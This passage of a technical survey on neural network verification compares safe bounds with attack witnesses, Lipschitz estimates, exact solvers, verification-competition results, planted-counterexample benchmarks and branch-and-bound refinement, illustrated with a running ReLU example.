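The gap also tends to widen as the input set grows. *FocusBranch* (2026) studies attacks that can change only a few pixels, but by any amount. It excludes images with a known successful attack within the limit, so the remaining images it fails to certify are unresolved. These are its results on 100 images for a network with 512 neurons.

| Pixels changed | Images with no known attack | Certified by FocusBranch | Certified by the rival verifier CoVerD |
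|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 4 | 72 | 70 | 67 |
| 5 | 57 | 52 | 30 |
| 6 | 46 | 29 | 13 |

With three pixels, both verifiers are exact on this test. With six pixels, FocusBranch leaves 17 images unresolved, but it still certifies more than twice as many images as CoVerD, regardless of how those 17 would be resolved.

### Why the same witnesses allow a fair comparison

If two bounds apply to the same question and the witness is the same, the error in the search cancels out:

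(bound A − witness) − (bound B − witness) = bound A − bound B.

In the running example, interval arithmetic gives a bound of 1 and the triangle relaxation gives 0.75. Their gaps from the same witness differ by 0.25, however bad that witness is.

| Witness value | Gap for intervals | Gap for triangles | Gap removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.45 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 50% |

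The two bounds can be ranked without a witness, but a witness helps show how much of the looseness the better method removes. The gap between a bound and the witness is never smaller than the bound's looseness, so the better method removes at least the percentage of the looseness shown in the last column. The true share here is 50%, and a poor witness gives a lower percentage.

For Salman and colleagues' PGD-trained network, a quick relaxation gave an upper bound of 71.34% on robust error, and the best layer-wise relaxation lowered this by 9.75 points. The exact solver put the true value between 16.25% and 34.37%, so the quick bound was between 36.97 and 55.09 points too high. The best relaxation removed between 18% and 26% of that looseness. This supports their conclusion that a perfect layer-wise relaxation would not be enough, even though the true robust error is unknown.

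Qin and colleagues used the gap to compare two relaxations of a physical law. They trained a small network to predict the next state of a pendulum that loses energy to friction, and required that the predicted energy never exceed the current energy. Energy depends on the square of the speed, so the verifier must relax squares and products as well as ReLUs. The relaxation that needs less compute limits each product separately. The other adds a *semidefinite* constraint, which makes all the squares and products consistent with each other.

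Suppose two quantities lie between −1 and 1, and the relaxed problem sets both to 0 and their squares to 0.25. This can happen because a convex relaxation includes averages of several real states. The separate limits allow the product to be anything from −1 to 1. The semidefinite constraint requires the square of the product to be at most 0.25 × 0.25, so the product must lie between −0.25 and 0.25.

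The extra constraint made little difference in the experiment. It certified 0.9% more of the test states when the input could change by up to 0.02, and 4.8% more for larger changes, up to 0.06. Qin and colleagues conclude that the relaxation requiring less computation is often good enough when the input set is small.

However, two relaxations can give similar results and both be loose. The pendulum's state has only three numbers, so Qin and colleagues could check a fine grid of 239,000 points. They compared this check with the relaxation that includes the semidefinite constraint, on a second pendulum network. At a radius of 0.02, the grid check found no violation for 73.98% of the test states, and the relaxation certified 70.00%. At 0.06, the difference was 22.05 points. A violation could still lie between grid points, but a fine grid in three dimensions is a far more thorough search than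 PGD, so most of that difference is probably due to looseness in the relaxation.

The cancellation fails if the witnesses differ. Suppose one paper reports the interval bound of 1 with a witness of 0.5, and another reports the triangle bound of 0.75 with a witness of 0. The gaps are 0.5 and 0.75, so the tighter bound appears looser. Comparing published gaps is therefore risky unless the papers use the same attack results, as the three in the table of later verifiers do.

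The comparison fails in the same way for other kinds of question. Qin and colleagues also bounded the expected error when a program reads several handwritten digits and adds them up. With pixel changes of up to 2/255, the share of test cases that the attack failed to break exceeded the share that the verifier certified by 4.2 percentage points for two digits, 14.1 for three and 26.1 for four. They suspect that their relaxation handles products of probabilities badly, which is plausible because each extra digit adds another factor. But each extra digit also gives the attack a larger space to search, so it may miss more failures. The gaps alone can't show how much of the increase comes from a looser bound and how much from a less effective attack.

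The evidence was much stronger for a different requirement, which limits how far a photograph classifier's answers may be from the correct category. For pixel changes up to 6/255, the gap was below 0.9 points, so fewer than 0.9% of the test images met the requirement without the verifier certifying them, however weak the attack was.

These percentages count only whether a bound passes a threshold, so a verifier that misses by 0.01 counts the same as one that misses by 50. *Beta-CROWN* therefore also compares the bounds themselves. For 100 random test images on each of two networks, it plots the proven minimum of the correct class's lead over the runner-up against the smallest lead that PGD found. β-CROWN came closer to PGD's value than a semidefinite method did on every image, and took about 3 minutes per image instead of 178. The triangle relaxation was much looser than both. Since PGD's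 value is the same for every method, this ranking doesn't depend on how well the attack worked.

### Lipschitz constants and the steepest slope found

A Lipschitz constant is itself a worst-case value, because it is the steepest slope a function reaches. The slope at any single input is a witness for it, and the product of the layers' norms is a safe bound. These numbers can differ enormously, so it makes more sense to compare them by division:

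bound ÷ steepest slope found = (bound ÷ true constant) × (true constant ÷ steepest slope found).

In the running example, the bound is the product of the norms, 3.16, and the true constant is 1. If someone checks the slope only at −0.9, −0.5 and −0.1, the steepest slope they find is 0, so the ratio of the bound to that slope is infinite. If they also check 0.3, they find a slope of 1, which is the true constant. The ratio is then 3.16, entirely because the bound is loose.

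*Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) measured this ratio for many networks. The simplest one sorts points in a 10-by-10 square into three classes. Its steepest slope at any training point was 135.8, and the product of the norms was 389.1, a ratio of about 2.9. Khromov and Singh then measured the slope at a million points spread over the whole square and found a maximum of 144.2. The training points came within about 6% of that maximum, and the product was probably about 2.7 times the true maximum. The paper explains that the training points came this close because the network is steepest near the boundaries between classes, and some training points lie near those boundaries.

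For ResNet50, a standard photograph classifier with 50 layers, the ratio was about 10⁴⁰. The product was already around 10²⁷ before training, which they attribute to the product growing exponentially with depth. They measured the slopes on 200,000 of the 1.2 million photographs because checking them all would have taken almost as much computation as training the network.

Only part of that ratio is looseness in the usual sense. The product covers every possible input, including images of pure noise, but Khromov and Singh measured slopes only at real photographs. The network could be far steeper at inputs far from any photograph. Khromov and Singh are mainly interested in what they call the *effective* Lipschitz constant, which covers only realistic inputs and inputs near them.

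To check whether they had missed steeper slopes in that region, they took the 1,000 photographs with the steepest slopes for a smaller network, ResNet18, and blended them to make a million new images. The slopes at these images were higher overall, but by less than a factor of two. On other networks, they tried attacked images and images unlike the training data, which also raised the estimate only slightly. These tests don't prove that the steepest slope near real photographs is close to the one they found. But even if the true steepest slope for ResNet50 were a thousand times steeper than the one they found, the product would still be 10³⁷ times too large for that region.

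This makes the steepest slope found a much better estimate than the product, but it is still a lower limit, so a certificate that used it as the Lipschitz constant would not be safe. For a vision transformer, Khromov and Singh report only the lower estimate, because attention multiplies input-dependent quantities together and has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. (The function x² has the same problem, since its slope keeps growing with x.)

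They also use Lipschitz constants to bound a variance. If someone trains the same kind of network many times from different random starting weights, the outputs at a given input will vary. Averaged over the test inputs, this variance is at most

3 × (A² + M²) × (average squared length of an input) + a constant,

where M is the average Lipschitz constant of the individual networks and A is the Lipschitz constant of the function obtained by averaging their outputs.

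Because the bound squares the constants, it magnifies any overestimate of them. Suppose every training run produced the running example, so the variance is zero, and the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, so their average square is 1/3. The first term of the bound is then 2 using the true constant of 1 for both A and M, but 20 using the product of the norms, √10.

Khromov and Singh calculated the bound with both the lower and the upper estimates of M, and found that the measured variance followed a similar trend. They describe the match as qualitative. With the lower estimate, the result is no longer guaranteed to lie above the true variance. The bound also limits only how much the outputs of networks with small Lipschitz constants can vary between training runs. It doesn't show that networks with large constants vary more, and Khromov and Singh leave a matching lower bound to future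 work.

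## Checking bounds against exact answers and problems built with known answers

The worst-case value lies somewhere between a safe bound and the best witness, and an attack alone can't show where. Researchers can check a verifier's bound against the true value if the network is small enough for them to compute that value exactly, or if they design a problem around an answer they already know.

### Solving small problems exactly

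A *mixed-integer program* is an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. It can describe a ReLU without any relaxation. Each unstable neuron, with an input z between l and u, gets a switch s that must be 0 or 1, and its output y must satisfy

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u × s and y ≤ z − l × (1 − s).

When s = 0, these conditions make y 0, and when s = 1, they make y equal z. If s could take any value between 0 and 1, the conditions would describe the triangle relaxation. In the running example, allowing fractional switches gives the triangle's bound of 0.75, while requiring whole-number switches gives the true maximum, 0.5. Salman and colleagues' exact results for small digit networks come from a program of this kind.

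*Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) uses mixed-integer programming to find a network's steepest slope over a chosen input set. A ReLU network is linear between its bends, so its slope depends only on which neurons are on. In the running example, the slope is s₁ − 2s₂, where s₁ is 1 when a is on and 0 when it is off, and s₂ does the same for b. A quick method might allow every combination of these values, including s₁ = 0 and s₂ = 1, which gives a slope of −2 and a Lipschitz bound of 2. But b is on only when x is above 0.5, where a is on too. The mixed-integer program excludes this impossible combination and finds the true constant, 1.

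The slopes used as witnesses can also be wrong. Software usually computes slopes by backpropagation, which has to pick a slope for a ReLU at zero, where the graph bends, and usually picks 0. The function x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals 0 for every x, so its true slope is 0 everywhere, but backpropagation gives a slope of 1 at x = 0. Jordan and Dimakis give conditions that rule out this kind of error, then use their exact constants to measure how tight faster estimates are. Their method is practical only for small networks.

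### What the unsolved problems leave out

The problems that an exact solver fails to finish are probably not typical. Most solvers start from a relaxation and split the problem into cases until the bounds settle the question. They finish fastest when the relaxation is nearly exact, so the solved problems tend to have tight bounds.

Suppose a solver finishes 80 of 100 problems, and the bound under test is loose by 0.1 on average for those 80. For the other 20 we have only the observed gap, which averages 0.5. Looseness lies between zero and the observed gap, so the average over all 100 problems is between 0.08 and 0.18. Reporting only the solved problems would give 0.1, close to the bottom of that range.

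Unsolved problems can matter a lot, as results from a benchmark in the 2026 verification competition show. Ladner and colleagues report these results for six image classifiers produced by *certified training*, which adjusts a network's weights partly to improve a proven bound. The verifier α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network. It ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks, or 5%. The last column below adds the timeouts to the certified images, which gives the highest robust accuracy the network could have. All figures in the table are percentages.

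| Images and largest pixel change | Network | Certified | Timed out | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 66.04 | 6.58 | 72.62 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 60.28 | 14.33 | 74.61 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 35.49 | 1.34 | 36.83 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 34.60 | 1.32 | 35.92 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 27.81 | 2.36 | 30.17 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 28.35 | 4.01 | 32.36 |

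In the first two rows, the wide network's certified accuracy is almost 6 points lower, but either network could be more robust. Excluding the timeouts would make the two look nearly identical, at 70.7% and 70.4%.

The competition used only 60 of these tasks and deliberately included slow ones. Of the ten tasks chosen for each network, three had timed out and three more had taken over 100 seconds. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60, or 63%, compared with 95% of the full set. The competition's time limit was shorter, but most of the difference comes from the choice of tasks.

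Exact results for one network may not carry over even to another network that computes the same function. The Relusplitter benchmark rewrites networks so that stable neurons become unstable while the function stays the same. For example, suppose a neuron's input z is always between 1 and 2, so the neuron is stable and outputs z. The expression

1.5 + ReLU(z − 1.5) − ReLU(1.5 − z)

also equals z, but both of its ReLUs are unstable. At z = 1.5, the triangle relaxation allows it to be as high as 1.75. The worst-case value of the whole network is unchanged, but a bound on it can become looser.

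In 2026, two tools solved all 120 Relusplitter problems, which use both original and rewritten networks, and proved that the requirement holds for 96 of them. SuperSimple, the competition's deliberately basic entry, proved 28 of those 96.

For these reasons, exact answers for small networks are limited evidence about large ones. One exact answer can disprove a general claim, such as "this relaxation is never more than 10% too high". But however many exact answers we have for small networks, the bounds could still be much looser on larger ones, where errors pass through more layers and the solver rarely finishes.

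### Exact answers for an average

Some small models have so few possible inputs that a computer can check them all. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) studies 151 small transformers trained to return the largest number in a short list. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ possible lists, or about 16.8 million. Running a model on all of them gives its exact accuracy, and the paper measures the bounds from proofs that take less computing against that figure.

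A shorter proof covers many lists with one argument, and can count them as correct only if the argument holds for the hardest of them. If a model answers 99% of lists correctly and a short proof guarantees 90%, the proof is loose by 9 points. Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing such proofs. They found that shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of how the model works, and that a more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was small errors with no regular structure. A short proof can't describe these errors individually, so it has to allow for their worst combination, in which they add up.

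These guarantees concern average accuracy over all lists, not the worst case. A proof of 90% accuracy allows the model to fail completely on one list in ten and doesn't identify which ones. The study shows that looseness can be measured when the full set of inputs is small, but this approach quickly becomes impractical as the lists get longer. Lists of twenty numbers would give about 10³⁶ possibilities.

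### Logic puzzles written as networks

Edoardo Manino made the SAT ReLU benchmark by generating 100 logic puzzles with known answers and turning each one into a network. Fifty of the puzzles have a solution and the other 50 don't. They have between 2 and 100 true-or-false variables, with conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Katz and colleagues used this type of puzzle to prove that verification is NP-complete.

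The network for a puzzle with v variables and c conditions has v inputs, each between 0 and 1, c + 2v hidden neurons, and two outputs. A counterexample is an input that makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0, and one exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

The following construction has these properties and the right number of neurons. For the condition above, the neuron

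ReLU(1 − A − (1 − B) − C)

gives 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. The first output is 1 minus the sum of all such neurons, so it reaches 1 only if none of them is positive. The second output has to reject fractional inputs. The running example can do this, since f(x) is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive everywhere in between. Adding up f over all the variables gives an output that is 0 only if every input is 0 or 1.

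Setting every variable to 0.5 shows why relaxations struggle with such a network. All the condition neurons give 0, because 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 is negative, so the first output is 1. The true second output is 0.5 for each variable, so the network rejects this input. But the triangle relaxation of f also allows the value 0 at 0.5, so under the relaxation the input is accepted whether or not the puzzle has a solution. A verifier therefore needs more than this relaxation to prove that a puzzle has no solution.

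In the 2026 competition, five tools proved all 50 unsolvable cases. Two others, NNV and n2v, found counterexamples for all 50 solvable puzzles but proved none of the unsolvable ones. SuperSimple, which uses only an attack and the linear bounds of CROWN and α-CROWN, received credit for 31 proofs but also incurred 14 penalties. Linear bounds could not prove any of these cases in the construction above, so either the benchmark's networks are arranged differently or rounding errors produced some of the 31 proofs. Rounding errors are plausible because the outputs sit right at the thresholds.

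### Counterexamples that attacks miss

A network with a known counterexample is a good test of soundness only if the verifier can't find the counterexample easily. Most verifiers run an attack before they compute any bounds, and a successful attack would end the test there. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) therefore trained networks to contain counterexamples that attacks usually miss.

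They picked a random input near the edge of the input set and trained the network to misclassify it. At the same time, they used PGD to search for other misclassified inputs and trained the network to classify those correctly. These aims conflict, and two adjustments made the training work. The loss stops increasing the wrong class's lead once it reaches 0.01, because a larger lead would make the counterexample easier to find. The training also reuses the attack inputs from the last 300 rounds, so that correcting new misclassifications doesn't bring back earlier ones.

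Zhou and colleagues then attacked each network with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps, plus a second suite of attacks, and kept only the counterexamples that the attacks did not find, which left 206 in 26 networks. On two networks where they measured it, the typical change needed to restore the correct answer was less than 0.001 per input, although the input set extended 0.2 or 0.5 in each direction. The running example would behave similarly if its flat part had a spike of width 0.0005. Twenty random starts would miss the spike about 99.5% of the time.

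Any verifier that certifies one of these 206 cases is wrong, and the table shows how often this happened. Some tools can split either the neurons or the inputs into cases, and Zhou and colleagues tested both settings.

| Verifier | False proofs | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | 10 of 206 | average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 7 of 206 | average pooling |
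| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | 10 of 206 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 4 of 206 | average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 of 206 | tanh and vision transformers |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 of 186 | none |
| PyRAT | 0 of 186 | none |

(The last two tools don't support the vision transformers.)

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed for the same reason. Both relied on a software library called auto_LiRPA to compute bounds. An average-pooling layer slides a window over an image and averages the pixels inside it, and the library assumed that the window always moves by its own width. When the windows overlapped, the library gave false bounds without any warning. The developers have since fixed this error. Comparing the two tools with each other might never have revealed it, because they agreed on the wrong answer. The cause of Marabou's errors is unknown, though its developers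 suspect the way it interacts with an outside solver.

Passing this test doesn't show that a verifier's bounds are tight, because a program that always answers "unknown" would pass. PyRAT made no false claims, but on the networks with two convolutional layers it certified 12.5% of the ordinary cases, those with no planted counterexample, compared with 32.5% for α,β-CROWN when splitting neurons. Looser bounds give an error fewer chances to produce a false proof. A planted counterexample, which the testers know but the verifier isn't given, also doesn't reveal the worst-case value, since another input could be worse.

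The 2026 competition used a newer version of the benchmark with 60 problems. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 45 of them, proved 14 and received one penalty. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, found counterexamples for 39, proved 14 and received no penalties. NeuralSAT received eight penalties.

### What the competition's scores measure

The annual competition is the broadest comparison of verifiers. Its main track in 2026 had 3,373 problems. Each has a network, a requirement and a time limit, and a tool can prove the requirement, give a counterexample or answer "unknown". A correct answer earns 10 points, an incorrect one loses 150, and "unknown" earns nothing, so a tool that guesses gains points on average only if it is right more than 93.75% of the time. The organisers then rescale each benchmark so that its best tool gets 100 points.

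| Tool | Solved | Proofs | Counterexamples | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

The leading tool solved 94% of the problems. SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. Better bounds and case-splitting probably explain much of that difference, though a basic tool also supports fewer kinds of network.

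The last column includes missing or invalid counterexamples, so it isn't a count of false proofs. Agate, a newcomer, had 955 incorrect results, and its developer says a late bug corrupted its counterexamples.

If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce a valid counterexample. Otherwise the organisers accept the answer "holds". This rule is sensible when nobody knows the true answer, but a false proof earns full points unless another tool finds a counterexample. In 2023, Marabou reported every problem in a vision transformer benchmark as verified, and nobody could produce a counterexample. Zhou and colleagues note that these results later turned out to be unsound.

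The same benchmark had a similar result in 2026, when a tool called ACT reported that all 200 requirements hold, while α,β-CROWN proved 123 and the other tools fewer. The benchmark's designers warn that it may fail to expose unsound verifiers because they removed the problems where a strong attack succeeded. ACT may be right about all 200, but on a benchmark of photographs in 100 classes it proved only 35 requirements, compared with 127 for α,β-CROWN, so its lead on harder networks needs an independent check. In the longer term, the organisers want to require every tool to supply a proof that others can check.

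Even if every answer is correct, the number of solved problems measures tightness only indirectly. Suppose one tool bounds the running example at 0.75 and another at 0.5. Both prove that f stays below 1, but only the second proves that it stays below 0.6. A benchmark with thresholds like 1 would show no difference between the tools, while on one with thresholds like 0.6 the second tool would solve every problem and the first would solve none, even though each tool's bound is equally loose in both cases.

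Benchmark designers affect how many problems a tool proves. For the 100-class photograph benchmark, they removed every problem that plain CROWN could prove, to make the benchmark harder. SuperSimple, which uses the same kind of bounds, proved none of the remaining requirements. That result is weak evidence of how tight CROWN's bounds are on an ordinary set of photographs.

Rankings also depend on the scoring system. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) ranked seven tools using the same points for right and wrong answers. Under an alternative scheme they considered, the fifth and sixth tools would have swapped places. Comparing tightness directly would require the tools to report their computed bounds as well as their verdicts.

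### Bounds that look tight because they are wrong

An unsound verifier can look unusually precise when its bound is compared with the result of a weak attack. Suppose a faulty program gives 0.42 as an upper bound for the running example, and the best witness found is 0.4, so the observed gap is 0.02. A correct program that returns 0.5 has a gap of 0.1 from the same witness, so it appears five times as loose even though its bound is exact. A better witness, such as x = 0.5, would show that 0.42 is too low.

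SobolBox, another entrant in 2026, shows how successful an unsound method can be. It samples a network's outputs, improves the highest and lowest values it finds, and answers "holds" if this range satisfies the requirement. The true range can be wider but not narrower, so the answer is not a proof, as its developer acknowledges. SobolBox was still credited with 204 proofs and had two incorrect results. Its numbers were good estimates of the worst case on many small problems, but they were not guaranteed bounds.

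Rounding can make a bound false even when the proof behind it is correct for exact arithmetic. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that a deployed network's output depends on the precision of the numbers and the order of the operations. In standard double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ calculated from left to right gives 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 has no exact representation and rounds to 2⁵³. Calculating 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 instead gives 1.

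An attacker can use this difference to hide behaviour from a verifier. Consider the running example with an extra term,

f(x) + 1 − c, where c = (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴.

In exact arithmetic, c is 1 and the worst-case value is 0.5, so a verifier that proves a bound of 0.5 seems to have no looseness. But on a computer using single precision, c is 0 and the output reaches 1.5, so the bound is 1 too low.

Szász and colleagues built classifiers that similarly detect their computing environment and change their answers accordingly. All the verifiers they tested failed to bound the output correctly. More precise arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because the bounds would still apply to the network computed with exact arithmetic, not to the deployed network. Careful outward rounding is not enough either if the verifier adds numbers in a different order from the deployed network. Some hardware changes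 the order between runs, so a guarantee would have to cover every order that could occur.

These networks are deliberate attacks, but ordinary rounding errors also affect the exact solvers used to check bounds. Szász and colleagues cite work from 2021 that exploited numerical errors inside a mixed-integer solver, so even a complete verifier can give a wrong answer if its arithmetic is imprecise.

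The 2026 competition changed its rules to handle outputs very close to the limit. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the problem's conditions by up to a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a requirement while another received credit for violating a slightly relaxed version of it. Under the new rule, the input must lie within the permitted set, with no tolerance. The organisers run the network on that input with a fixed version of standard software and check the output.

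If the output violates the requirement without any tolerance, the counterexample counts as correct, and any tool that answered "holds" receives a penalty. If the output misses a violation by at most 0.0001, the counterexample still earns full points, but it can't be used to penalise other tools. Suppose the requirement is that f(x) stays below 0.50005, which is true because the maximum is 0.5. A tool that offers x = 0.5 as a counterexample misses a violation by 0.00005, so it earns 10 points, the same as a tool that proves the requirement.

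## Refining the bound and checking its own solution

A program that computes a safe bound usually also finds the input that maximises the relaxed problem. Running the real network on that input takes almost no time and gives a witness. The observed gap between the safe bound and the network's output on that input is an a posteriori limit on how loose the safe bound can be, and finding it requires neither a separate attack nor any theory about the network's weights.

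### Running the model on the relaxation's answer

In the running example, the triangle relaxation reaches its maximum of 0.75 at x = 0.5. The network actually outputs 0.5 there, so the worst-case value lies between 0.5 and 0.75, and the bound is at most 0.25 too high. The a priori theorem for the same relaxation guaranteed only that the error was at most 2.

The same run helps locate the error. Comparing the neurons' relaxed values with their real ones shows that the whole discrepancy is in a, so the relaxation of a needs tightening.

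The check is less informative when the relaxed problem has its maximum at an input where the real output is not highest. If the lower linear bound on b has a slope of 0, the resulting upper bound is f(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2, which is highest at x = 1. The real output there is 0, so the check shows only that the error is at most 1, although the true error is 0.5. With a slope of 0.25, the upper bound is 0.75 at every x, so a program could return any input, including x = −1, where the output is also 0. Starting an attack from the relaxed solution can improve the witness. Small gradient steps from x = 1 lead to the peak, but from x = −1 they leave x unchanged because the graph is flat there.

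### The rank-one test

Semidefinite relaxations have a matching test. Anderson and colleagues describe a version that lists the number 1, the inputs and the neurons' outputs, then works with the table of all products of pairs from that list. For the running example, the list is 1, x, a, b. The rules for a become a ≥ 0, a ≥ x and a² = a × x, which together hold exactly when a = ReLU(x).

If the table comes from a real input, every row is a multiple of the first row, so the table has *rank one*. This condition makes the exact problem hard. The relaxation drops it and requires only that the table be positive semidefinite, meaning that no weighted sum of the listed quantities has a negative square.

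Sometimes the best table has rank one anyway. Its first row then contains a real input and the real values of all the neurons. The output for that input equals the bound, so the bound is exact.

On the running example, the relaxation gives 0.75, with this table (b² and the other products involving b can be zero):

| | 1 | x | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| x | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
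| a | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row gives x = 0.5, but the entry for x² is 1 instead of 0.25, so no real input produces this table. Running the network at x = 0.5 again limits the error to 0.25.

A higher rank doesn't prove that the bound is loose. If a network reaches its maximum at two different inputs and the bound is exact, the average of their two tables is also a best solution, and its rank is two. Rounding errors also keep the rank of a computed table from being exactly one in almost every case. Running the network on the input in the first row is a useful check either way.

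Anderson and colleagues measure the distance from rank one by subtracting the square of each input from the table's entry for that square and summing the differences. In the table above, this gives 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. They prove that the total is at most a quarter of the sum of the squared widths of the input ranges. In this example, that limit is 1. Restricting x to the range from 0 to 1 lowers the limit to 0.25, and the semidefinite bound falls from 0.75 to about 0.60. Smaller input sets therefore bring the relaxation closer to an exact answer.

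### Branch and bound, step by step

Branch and bound uses this effect systematically:

1. Compute a safe bound for the whole input set, and run the model on at least one input to get a witness.
2. Split the set into two pieces, and compute a safe bound for each piece.
3. Run the model on inputs from the new pieces, and keep the best witness found so far.
4. Take the highest bound over all the pieces as the new safe bound for the whole set.
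5. Set aside any piece whose bound is no higher than the best witness, because it can't contain anything worse.
6. Split the piece with the highest bound and repeat, until the safe bound and the witness are close enough or time runs out.

For the running example with the triangle relaxation, one split at x = 0 is enough. Between −1 and 0 both neurons give zero, so the bound there is 0. Between 0 and 1, a equals x and needs no relaxation, so

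f(x) ≤ x − 2·max(0, x − 0.5),

which is at most 0.5. The higher of the two bounds is 0.5, and the witness at x = 0.5 has the same value, so the bound is exact.

Interval arithmetic needs more splits. The next table shows the results of repeatedly halving the piece with the highest bound and running the network at the midpoint of every piece.

| Splits | Piece with the highest bound | Safe bound | Best witness value | Observed gap |
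|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 to 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.5 to 0.5625 | 0.5625 | 0.5 | 0.0625 |

From the third split on, each split halves the gap, and the eighth brings it below 0.01. Someone who stops after the fourth still has a guarantee that the output never exceeds 0.625, and knows that this bound is at most 0.125 too high. Methods that give a valid bound even when stopped early are called *anytime* methods. The guarantee holds only if the program takes the highest bound across all the pieces, including those it did not split further.

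For ReLU networks, the process can always reach an exact answer. Zhang and colleagues explain that a network has finitely many neurons, and once the splits have fixed every neuron as on or off, the remaining problem is linear and needs no relaxation. Most verifiers stop much earlier, as soon as they settle whether the requirement holds. If the requirement is that f(x) stays below 0.7, the interval version finishes after four splits, with a bound still 25% above the worst-case value.

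### When the bound stops improving

A bound that has stopped falling can still be far from exact. In the interval table, the first two splits left the bound at 1, twice the worst-case value, and the third lowered it to 0.75.

Anderson and colleagues found a much larger error in a bound that had stopped improving. They built networks with random weights, five inputs, five outputs and ten neurons in each hidden layer, then split the input set in two. The table compares the triangle-relaxation linear program with the semidefinite relaxation. Each row gives four safe bounds on the same output of a different network.

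| Hidden layers | Linear program | After a split | Semidefinite | After a split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.16 | 7.03 | 4.70 | 4.65 |
| 2 | 46.29 | 44.89 | 2.42 | 1.94 |
| 4 | 5,229.32 | 5,229.32 | 179.79 | 167.34 |
| 6 | 326,743.55 | 326,743.34 | 3,245.41 | 3,050.69 |

With four hidden layers, the split made no visible difference to the linear program's bound. Yet the semidefinite bound shows that the worst-case value is at most 167.34, so the linear program's bound was at least 5,061 too high. The split removed the relaxation error at one neuron in the first layer, but the errors at all the other neurons still compounded through the later layers.

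A bound can also stop improving because it is already exact. On small networks with one hidden layer, splitting had no noticeable effect on the semidefinite bound, and Anderson and colleagues suspect that there was little or no error left to remove. A loose bound can also stop improving, so lack of progress doesn't show that a bound is tight. A witness close to the bound can confirm that it is tight, and another method can prove it loose by producing a lower safe bound.

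With some verifiers, a split can even make the computed bound worse. α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes separately on each piece, and the search on a smaller piece may end with worse slopes than the search on the larger one. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted how often this happens on five image classifiers. On four of them, the bound got worse in at most 0.3% of the steps from a piece to one of its halves, and on the fifth in 3.4%. A bound that holds on a whole piece also holds on each half, so a program can keep the older bound and the guarantee need not weaken.

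### Choosing where to split

Anderson and colleagues prove that splitting at the bend of every neuron makes the linear program exact for a network with one hidden layer. However, n neurons can require 2ⁿ linear programs, so a practical method has to choose a few neurons to split.

Their rule picks the neuron with the largest term in the optimistic (ε = 0) version of their a priori error bound. In the running example, the rule picks neuron a and splits at its bend, which makes the bound exact.

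Splitting at the bend of b, x = 0.5, doesn't help if the program keeps the old pre-activation bounds for a, because both pieces include x = 0.5, where the triangle still allows a to be 0.75. If the program recomputes the bounds for a on each piece, the triangle on the left piece gives a ≤ (x + 1)/3, which is 0.5 at x = 0.5, and the answer is exact again.

Anderson and colleagues tested the rule on a small network that identifies species of iris from four measurements. They took ten flowers, allowed each measurement to change by up to 0.1, and tried splitting at each of the network's three neurons. Splitting at the neuron the rule ranked first proved that all ten classifications were stable. The other two splits and the linear program without a split proved none of them stable. The lowest-ranked split gave the same bounds as no split, so half of its computing time was wasted.

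When they added a second layer of five neurons, the rule still chose the best of the splits they compared, although the theory behind it covers only one hidden layer.

### Choosing which piece to examine next

A verifier must also choose the order in which it checks the pieces. If the requirement holds, the verifier must eventually prove that for every piece, but if the requirement fails, it can stop at the first real violation. Zhang and colleagues designed a tool called Oliva to find violations sooner. Oliva scores each unfinished piece by the number of splits that produced it and by how far its bound misses the requirement. Splitting reduces relaxation error, so a piece whose bound still misses by a wide margin after many splits is more likely to contain a real violation.

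In a small worked example, the first split leaves two pieces whose bounds miss the requirement by 2 and 1.8. Oliva next splits the piece with the larger miss and finds a violation there, with two fewer bound computations than taking the pieces in order. A second version sometimes chooses the less promising piece, especially early on, in case the scores are misleading.

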